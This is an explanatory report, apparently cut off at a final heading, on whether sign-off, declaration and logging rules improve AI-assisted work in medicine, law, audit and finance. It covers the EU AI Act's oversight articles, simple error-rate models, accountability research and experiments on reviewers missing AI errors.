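# Do sign-off and logging requirements improve the quality of AI-assisted professional work?

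## What the rules require and how their effect can be measured

Sign-off requirements make a named person answer for a piece of AI-assisted work before it goes out, and logging requirements make an organisation keep a record of how the work was produced. Hospitals, courts, banks, audit firms and software companies have all adopted versions of these rules, many since AI systems became good enough to draft a medical report, a legal brief or a block of code. The reasoning is that AI systems make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, and a qualified person who has to sign the work should find them before others rely on it.

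Whether that happens is an empirical question and is hard to study. A requirement can reduce errors, but it can also take up a professional's time without reducing them, or add new ones when a reviewer changes something that was right. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the example of software that removes noise and corrects colour in photographs according to fixed criteria. They expect that a person who kept intervening would probably cause more errors.

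### Four requirements that often go by one name

Phrases such as "human oversight" and "human in the loop" cover at least four different demands.

- **Sign-off** is a requirement that a named person review and approve a piece of work before anyone uses it. The approval leaves a trace. The review often does not.
- **A declaration** is a signed statement that AI was used, or that someone checked its output. A person can truthfully declare that they used AI without having read a line of what it wrote.
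- **Written reasons** oblige the reviewer to put down why they accepted the AI's output or overrode it.
- **Logging** means keeping a record of what an AI system produced and what people then did with it. Software usually does this automatically, so it asks nothing of the reviewer at the time.

These measures would improve work in different ways, if they do so at all. Sign-off depends on the reviewer reading carefully at the time. A requirement to write down reasons depends on the writing making the reviewer think. A declaration warns the recipient and exposes the signer to trouble if it is false. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report for one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer who watches performance drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system.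 Logging mainly serves systemic oversight, because a log may help someone else find a pattern months later but cannot correct the document under review.

Sign-off and logging requirements take different forms in different professions. In a hospital, software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and drafts the report, and a radiologist reads the scan, corrects the draft and signs it. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot signs the filing, which vouches for the cases it cites, and some courts also want a separate declaration about AI. A bank's credit officer approves a loan that a scoring model recommended, and must give a written reason for any decision that departs from the score. In a software team, an engineer reads and approves a coding agent's change before it goes into the product, and the version-control system logs who approved it and when.

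*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, gives an example in which an audit team uses an AI tool to summarise a company's board minutes and identify the most important passages. The auditor records on the audit file that they used the tool and how its output shaped their further work and conclusions. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. Reviewing the summary involves more than signing it off, and may require the auditor to read the source material and confirm that the summary conveys the key information accurately. The FRC's announcement of the guidance, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), states that accountability for AI tools and audit quality is unchanged, so responsibility does not move to the software.

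### What the EU AI Act asks, and from when

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Articles 12, 14 and 26, on records and oversight, cover "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes AI for credit assessment, hiring and law enforcement, and AI inside certain regulated products such as medical devices.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risky situations and monitor how the systems behave in use. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26*, also on the Commission's site, requires the deployer, the organisation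 that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and normally to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions store these logs with the records they must already keep under financial law.

These articles require less sign-off than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but it generally does not require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the log must identify them. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum work. None of the three articles requires a reviewer to record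 why they accepted or rejected an output.

And none of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble blames late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision, which had made compliance heavier than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

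| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labelling certain AI-generated text (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 14 and 26 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | Deferred to 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Deferred to 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses subject to the 2027 date, and the law firm Reed Smith confirms that medical devices stay in the regime, with the 2028 date. The same regulation softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough.

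Article 50, which does apply, requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest to label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a motive to call almost anything a review. The European Commission (2026) tries to prevent that in its guidelines on the article, which define review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Spell-checking does not qualify, nor does an editor's approval without real engagement with the text, and the exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off. The rule covers little professional work, however, because it does not apply to a consultant's advice to a client or an organisation's internal documents. The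 separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output does not seem to cover program code either, according to the law firm William Fry's reading of the guidelines.

Because of the delay, nobody can yet have measured how Articles 12, 14 and 26 affect the quality of work once they are binding. For now, the evidence has to come from narrower rules, older rules and experiments. Guidance documents cannot fill the gap. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found expectations of testing and oversight in both sets, but points out that requiring checks does not establish that they work.

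### Reviewing and appearing to review

People who must sign off on AI-assisted work commonly fail in two ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. For example, a radiologist may see a bleed on a scan but still pass the scan as clear because the software found nothing. *Rubber-stamping* is approving work without examining it enough to find errors. The two can occur together, but a person with automation bias may have examined the work carefully and still deferred to the machine. More time for review might fix rubber-stamping, but it would not necessarily change the radiologist's decision.

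Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of that clause, finds the focus on providers inadequate because the design of the work and its context also cause the bias. An employer who allots ninety seconds to each case contributes to the bias even if the software displays a warning about it.

Rules can easily create that kind of workload by accident. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists two exercises with 41 student answers each, already graded by an AI system, and told them that university rules required a person to check the grading. Participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their own accounts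 of this short workshop exercise show how a rule that sounds reasonable can give reviewers an impossible task, but provide little evidence of how many wrong grades such checking misses.

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A signature is not evidence that any of these conditions is met. Gaube and colleagues are especially worried about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, because these look like control from the outside.

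### Four set-ups, and the comparison that tests a rule

Researchers can measure the quality of work done by a person alone, by AI alone, by a person with AI, and by a person with AI under a sign-off or logging requirement. Comparing each pair of these set-ups answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Person alone and AI alone | Which of them is more accurate |
| Person alone and person with AI | Whether the tool helps the professional |
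| AI alone and person with AI | Whether the professional adds anything to the tool |
| Person with AI, without and with the requirement | Whether the requirement helps |

Only the last row is a test of sign-off, declarations, written reasons or logging. Most studies report one of the others.

The apparent effect of a sign-off rule depends on what the signed work is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that out of 1,000 scan reports, radiologists working alone leave 50 with a serious error and the software alone leaves 60. Radiologists who use the software as they see fit leave 40, and the same radiologists under a sign-off rule leave 38. The rule therefore prevented two errors. Comparing the signed reports with the software alone would suggest that it prevented 22, and comparing them with radiologists working alone would suggest 12, because both comparisons include the improvement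 that radiologists using the software had already achieved without the rule. For the same reason, meeting even the demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people and AI together outperform either alone, would not show how much the rule contributed.

The right baseline depends on what people would do without the rule. Professionals who already read every draft will gain little from a rule that requires it. If AI output would otherwise go straight to the customer, the baseline is unreviewed AI output, and a study comparing it with reviewed output comes close to testing the rule. A requirement can also change who uses AI. A lawyer who dislikes having to declare AI use may stop using it or use it without saying so. A study that counts errors only in declared AI work will then miss part of the effect, which is a reason to count errors in all the work the rule covers.

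The same rule can also require very different amounts of review depending on how the AI system is configured. Yorke had an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable configurations, and applied one hypothetical rule throughout: send any output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. Accuracy barely differed, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the result shows how much work the rule creates but not how many errors it removes.

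### What counts as better work

The outcome of most interest is the number of errors that reach the patient, client, court or user. That number rises with the *AI error rate*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review, and with the *false correction rate*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. It falls with the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Studies that report only how many mistakes reviewers caught leave out the correct work they spoiled. The number of overrides is an even worse measure, because an override can either correct an error or introduce one.

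Sign-off and logging take time, which costs money and can also lower quality. The FRC warned in *AI in audit* (2025) that over-documentation can divert effort from work that would do more for the audit. It accepts a thinner record of a research tool if the auditor checks all of the tool's outputs against the cited sources. Its 2026 guidance similarly allows lighter review where a tool has tested well and staff know how to use it. *Selective review* means giving more human review to cases judged risky or uncertain, and less to the rest.

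Harm is the outcome people ultimately care about, but researchers seldom measure it directly because serious harm is rare and often surfaces late. They count errors instead, which is an imperfect substitute because a missed haemorrhage and a misspelt name each count as one error. A requirement is a *complementary control* if it makes AI-assisted work better than the same work would be without it, by enough to justify the extra time and effort. In the invented hospital, an extra minute on each report would probably be justified if it prevented two serious errors per 1,000 reports, but probably not if it prevented only two typing mistakes.

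No single kind of study can show whether a given rule meets that standard. Theory can predict when review should be worthwhile, but not how well real reviewers perform. In laboratory experiments, researchers can plant known errors and vary one condition at a time, but participants have less at stake than professionals at work and usually know they are being watched. Field trials cover real work, but most involve one organisation and one tool, and few vary the requirement itself. A natural experiment, in which a rule change lets researchers compare similar work with and without a requirement, comes closest to the right comparison, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Work records show how long people spent and what they changed, but not whether they were thinking; surveys add what people are willing to say about that. Incident reports show that approved work can still be wrong,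 and often explain how, but they cannot provide an error rate because nobody reports the errors that reviewers quietly fix.

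## When a required review should help, in theory

A short formula shows when review reduces errors and when it adds to them. Let e be the AI error rate, d the detection rate and f the false correction rate. A reviewer misses a fraction 1 − d of the wrong outputs and spoils a fraction f of the correct ones, so

share of errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without the review, the share would be e. Review therefore helps only if the errors it removes, e × d, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − e) × f.

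Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of correct ones. These rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones takes experiments. For 1,000 documents, the arithmetic gives:

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 19.8 | 23.8 |

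When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 5.8%. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to 2.38%, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct outputs to spoil. Review breaks even at an AI error rate of f/(d + f), or about 3.2%. A useful review rule can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. To reduce errors when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, this reviewer would have to spoil less than about 0.6% of correct outputs.

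A review that reduces errors may still cost more than it saves. If each review costs £10, reviewing 1,000 documents costs £10,000. At an AI error rate of 10%, the reviews prevent 42 errors, so they pay for themselves if the average error costs more than about £240. At 5%, they prevent only 11, and the average error would have to cost more than about £910. An organisation whose errors cost £500 on average should therefore keep the review if the error rate is 10% and drop it if the rate is 5%.

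Errors also differ in how much harm they do. At an AI error rate of 1%, the reviewer removes 6 errors and adds about 20, but the review could still be worthwhile if the removed errors were missed haemorrhages and the added ones were clumsy rewordings. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the removed errors would have to be, on average, at least 3.3 times as harmful as the added ones to justify the review. This is an argument for telling reviewers to look for serious mistakes and leave the prose alone.

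### What a second signature adds

An obvious way to reduce missed errors is to require a second sign-off. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of the AI's errors, 16% of the errors remain (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% after one review.

It is generous to assume that two reviewers catch errors independently. An error that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other, and each may relax because the other is there. If each relies on the other and catches only 35% of errors, then 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, survive. That is slightly more than with one careful reviewer, at up to twice the cost. Two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer whenever each catches less than about 37% of errors.

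Additional reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work. If 10% of AI outputs contain errors, one careful review lowers the error rate to 5.8%. A second review, equally careful and fully independent, lowers it by only 1.6 percentage points more, to 4.2%. Adding more such reviewers can never bring the rate below 3.2%, because at that level each new reviewer adds as many errors as they remove.

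### Why people check less as the AI gets better

The detection rate depends on how hard the reviewer looks, and a reviewer has less to gain from looking hard when errors are rare. Suppose skimming a document catches 20% of errors and careful reading catches 60%, but careful reading takes extra effort that the reviewer values at £4. Their employer pays a bonus for every document that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by four percentage points, so a bonus of £100 is just enough to make it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be £1,000.

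The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that a rational organisation may even prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because when the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who reads nothing will pass almost all of them.

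Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a fixed share of the AI's outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the simplest version of their model, the detection rate equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the value of the bonus to the reviewer, and does not depend on the AI's accuracy. They developed the scheme for people who label data. A hospital using it would need a very reliable way to remove a planted false finding from a patient's report before a doctor acted on it. The scheme also works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary ones.

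*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone or give it to an AI system, and who can then check the AI's result or leave it unchecked. The reward for checking rises with the AI's error rate and with the worker's personal stake, which is what they gain from success plus what they lose from failure. The worker weighs this reward against the effort of checking and of redoing the task if they find an error. In the model, a slight difference in the ability to spot errors can separate a worker who checks from one who does not check at all.

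In this model, a worker who stops checking has correctly concluded that checking is not worthwhile for them, even though it would be for the institution. No one in the model has automation bias, so software warnings about over-reliance, which designers might add to satisfy the EU AI Act, would not change the worker's decision.

Both models leave out false corrections, in which a reviewer changes work that was already correct, so in them more checking always means fewer errors. This overstates the benefit of review when the AI is very accurate. In that case, an incentive scheme that makes people check harder could also lead them to change correct work more often.

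### When people misjudge the tool

A reviewer decides how much to check based on how good they believe the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models what happens when that belief is wrong. In the model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time reviewing and correcting the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time they expect to produce the most successful projects.

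If the worker knows how capable the AI is, a better AI leads to less review per project, more projects and more successes. A worker who overestimates the AI reviews too little. If the overestimate is large enough, a better AI produces fewer successes over some range of AI capability, and in part of that range the worker would do better without AI. A worker who underestimates the AI reviews too much. Output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

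This example uses invented numbers in Qi and Wang's equations to illustrate the size of these effects. A worker has 100 hours, and each project takes 90 minutes to set up. The AI is right 70% of the time, and ten minutes of review corrects 63% of its wrong outputs.

| What the worker has and believes | Minutes per project after set-up | Projects finished | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
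| No AI | 25 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| AI, believed right 50% of the time | 18 | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| AI, believed right 70% of the time (correct) | 12 | 59 | 54 | 5 |
| AI, believed right 90% of the time | 0 | 67 | 47 | 20 |

The overconfident worker delivers about as many successful projects as a worker without AI, but has 20 failures instead of 4. A manager who counted only successes would hardly notice the difference. The sceptic gives up roughly one successful project and has the lowest failure rate. Even the well-informed worker has a slightly higher failure rate than they would without AI (about 9% instead of 8%), because in this model the only penalty for a failed project is the lost reward.

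Sign-off may therefore help even when workers aren't careless. Where a failure harms a patient or a client, a worker who maximises output will review too little even if they judge the AI perfectly, and a required minimum of review could correct this. Qi and Wang find a similar conflict between worker and firm. Because the firm pays for each use of the AI, it wants more human effort per project than the worker chooses to give, so its profit can rise if the worker somewhat underestimates the AI.

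Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang point out that AI tools change quickly and perform unevenly across tasks, so lessons from last year's system or from a different kind of document may mislead.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Professionals also check their work because they expect to have to explain it to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock, a psychologist, said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve judgement, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, they must respect the audience but not know its views, and they must not feel pressed to defend something they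 have already said or done.

The audience's views matter because someone who knows what the audience wants can simply supply it. Someone who does not know has to look for a position that will stand up to any reasonable objection, and Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that this leads to more systematic and even-handed thinking. Sign-off rules usually meet the timing condition, since the reviewer knows from the start that they will have to sign. They may fail the condition that the audience's views be unknown. A junior lawyer who knows that the partner wants the brief filed by five o'clock can probably guess that the partner hopes they will approve it.

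Accountability research also distinguishes between process and outcome accountability. Under *process accountability*, reviewers have to justify how they reached their decision, for example which sources they opened and what they compared. Under *outcome accountability*, they answer only for whether the finished work was right. Patil and colleagues found that most laboratory research favoured process accountability, which led to better-calibrated probability estimates, a more thorough search for information and less persistence with failing projects. One explanation is that outcome accountability puts people under more stress, gives them no guidance on how to be right and punishes them for bad luck.

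Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these benefits carry over to workplaces. Experimenters mostly left people under process accountability to guess what a good procedure was, and having to guess may have made them think. An employer normally spells the procedure out, so staff can comply without thinking much. Experimenters may also have treated these participants with more respect, since they often interviewed them about their reasoning, while some people accountable for outcomes got only a cash bonus for accuracy. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that process rules become ritual, with people spending their effort on looking rigorous. This seems likely to happen with a form on which the reviewer ticks "I have verified the AI output" four hundred times a month.

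The individual experiments had mixed results. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, report that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability when people could add up separate pieces of evidence, but not when they had to interpret the pieces in combination. In the 2017 experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify a judgement only made people less confident. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a forecasting study from the same year, found that people who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. If De Langhe and colleagues' distinction holds for AI review, requiring written reasons should help more with checking that each cited case exists than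 with judging whether an argument is sound.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tetlock and Mellers use the example of analysts who must decide whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. Pressure on the analysts can't settle the question when some of the evidence fits either answer, but it can change how much evidence they require before raising the alarm.

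The same applies to a reviewer who fears the consequences of missing an error. They will become quicker to suspect the AI, which raises both the detection rate and the false correction rate. In the standard version of signal detection theory, which Tetlock and Mellers draw on, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs can move to catching 77% and spoiling 6% with no gain in skill. At an AI error rate of 10%, errors after review would rise from 5.8% to about 7.7%, even though management would see the reviewer catching more mistakes.

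### Three ways a log could change the work

Logging can affect quality only by changing what people do. It could deter careless review, help an organisation learn from past errors, or encourage reviewers to agree with the AI to protect themselves.

**Deterrence** works if reviewers expect somebody to look at the log and act on it. It is weak if the auditor checks only whether the signed documents were correct. Suppose a reviewer signs 1,000 documents without reading them, the AI is wrong in 1% of them, and an auditor checks a random 5%. On average, the auditor will find only one faulty document for every 2,000 signed. Deterrence should be stronger if the log also shows how the reviewer worked, such as whether they opened the source documents and for how long, because the auditor can then notice missing review even when the output is correct. But a reviewer who knows what the software measures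 can satisfy this kind of process accountability by opening the sources and leaving them on the screen unread.

**Learning from past errors** can lower the AI's error rate, if developers use the log to fix the system, and can help direct review to where it is most useful. Take the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, for which reviewing everything raised errors from 10 to 23.8 per 1,000 documents. Suppose the log shows that 7 of the 10 errors occur in a recognisable group of 100 documents. Reviewing only that group would leave about 7.7 errors per 1,000, fewer than with either no review or full review.

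In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for deciding which cases a clinician should review. They recorded 16 AI systems answering 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They then replayed the recordings to find the rule that would meet an accuracy target with the fewest clinician reviews, and tested that rule on cases they had held back. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, one needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. An organisation that knew only their average accuracy would have expected to need the same number of reviewers for both. This method works only when review comes at the end, because a person who steps in halfway changes what the AI does next.

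Past errors are also useful for the planted tests that Yin and colleagues propose, because real AI mistakes that a person later corrected resemble future mistakes more closely than artificial ones do. But a log of overrides does not show which overrides were justified. Qi and Wang describe this as a bias in what people can learn, since people usually discover whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. If a credit officer turns down an applicant whom the software would have approved, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. The organisation therefore has to establish the correct answer separately for at least a sample of cases.

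**Defensive agreement** is the risk that logging will make it dangerous for reviewers to disagree with the AI. If a radiologist wrongly overrules the software, the log shows that they ignored a correct warning. If they agree with the software and both are wrong, the mistake is not theirs alone. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar herding among fund managers, who stay close to the consensus because they can't all be fired. Suppose a wrong override brings twice the blame of a wrong agreement. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will then overrule the AI only when they are more than two-thirds sure that it is wrong. If they think there is a 60% chance that it is wrong, they will still approve its output.

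Defensive agreement lowers both the detection rate and the false correction rate, so it does not always make the work worse. Suppose it halved the detection rate to 30% and cut false corrections from 2% to 0.5%. At an AI error rate of 10%, errors after review would rise from 5.8% to about 7.5%. At an AI error rate of 1%, they would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, which is still higher than the 1% without review.

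### Who takes the blame

The formula for review compares reviewed AI output with unreviewed AI output. Ben Green, whose work In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* draws on, argues that requiring human oversight can also affect whether an organisation uses the AI at all. In a 2022 article on 41 policies for government algorithms, he argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial tools look acceptable without fixing their flaws.

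Suppose that professionals working alone make errors in 6% of cases, and that a new tool is wrong in 20%. Nobody would use the tool unsupervised. With a sign-off rule and the careful reviewer from the earlier examples, the tool's error rate falls from 20% to 9.6%. But if managers adopted the tool because of the rule, the error rate of the work has risen from 6% to 9.6%. In-Mind adds that there is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but limited evidence that the human reduces errors. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, whether or not the approval made it more accurate.

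Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person who signs to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. The faulty guidance from the instruments, and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipes, got much less attention.

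Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that explaining a failure only by those mistakes leaves their causes in place. In AI-assisted work, an organisation that disciplines the signer after each failure may never lower the AI error rate or allow more time for review.

Neither argument defeats the case for a named signer, because someone harmed by an AI-drafted report needs a person who has to explain what happened, correct the record and, where the law provides for it, pay compensation. This redress has value even if the signer's review prevents no errors, so comparing error rates will not measure that value.

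Responsibility also gives the signer a reason to check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a larger personal loss from failure raises the reward for checking just as a larger bonus does. A doctor or lawyer who could lose their licence over a serious mistake already has far more at stake than the £1,000 bonus in the earlier example, and their employer avoids the absurd expense of paying that bonus for every correct document. A modest detection rate may be enough to justify a review. A reviewer who catches one error in five and spoils 0.5% of correct outputs still reduces a 10% error rate to about 8.5%, which justifies a £10 review if the average error costs more than about £650.

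This reply is convincing only if the signer can do something about the errors. A higher penalty will not help a reviewer find more errors if they have no time to read and no access to the sources, and it may lead them to make defensive changes instead. Huang and colleagues also find that changing workers' incentives does not always move the institution's results in the same direction. Redress depends on who can pay. Naming a junior employee does little for an injured client if it shifts the claim away from the company that chose the tool and set the workload. If the employer remained liable alongside the signer, the client could still seek redress from the company, the signer would still have a motive to check, and the employer would have a reason to allow enough time for the review.

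## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A signer can prevent only the errors they notice. To measure how many they notice, researchers give professionals AI output that contains mistakes and count the mistakes that remain in the approved version. These experiments estimate the detection rate and, less often, the false correction rate, which are the two figures about reviewers in the formula for useful review. Most compare people who saw a wrong AI answer with people who saw a right one or none, and none tests the effect of a sign-off rule.

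### How many wrong outputs get through

Patients in the US often write to their doctors through an online portal, and many health systems use AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work for a study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care physicians to check and edit 18 drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

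PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four AI-generated drafts. The average physician missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the error involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts with errors unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A log of edits would have made those reviews look more careful than they were.

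Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But the study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so its estimate is rough, and a different set of errors could have produced a very different one.

Reviewers do much better on some kinds of AI output. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking a dictated note can remember what they said, so a wrong word stands out, whereas a physician checking a drafted reply has to work out what the right answer would have been. Omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reviewer must recognise that something is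 absent. The drafts about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis both had omissions.

### Errors that people would have caught on their own

A missed error does not prove that the AI misled the reviewer, who might have made the same mistake alone because hard cases mislead both people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which physicians saw the AI's suggested diagnosis with others in which the software generated a suggestion but did not show it. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and physicians who did not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about 70% of the errors that look like deference to the AI would have happened without it.

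The effect was larger in mammography. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, examined them again with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

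The median reader recognised 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when reading without it, and 39% when reading with it. Everyone used the AI in the second round, when any memory of the cases should have helped, so the order of the rounds probably doesn't explain the drop. Readers also looked around the images slightly less with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the drop in cancers recognised, so less thorough searching probably explains only part of it. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

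With AI, the same readers correctly passed 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. One explanation is that readers can examine and reject a wrong mark but have nothing to check when a mark is missing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports reading times that fit this explanation, with 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none.

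The 60 cases were chosen to include many AI errors, so the results show what happens when the software is wrong but are weak evidence of its overall effect. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate on average with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limits that Taib and colleagues acknowledge, including that they used only one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

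An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) made automation bias in radiology widely known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

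Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

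Physicians who received error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice. The errors affected only half the cases, so accuracy on those cases probably fell by about twice the average drop of 14 points. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

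Sign-off may encourage reviewers to defer to the AI, because they usually start from its draft. A study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

### Whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague

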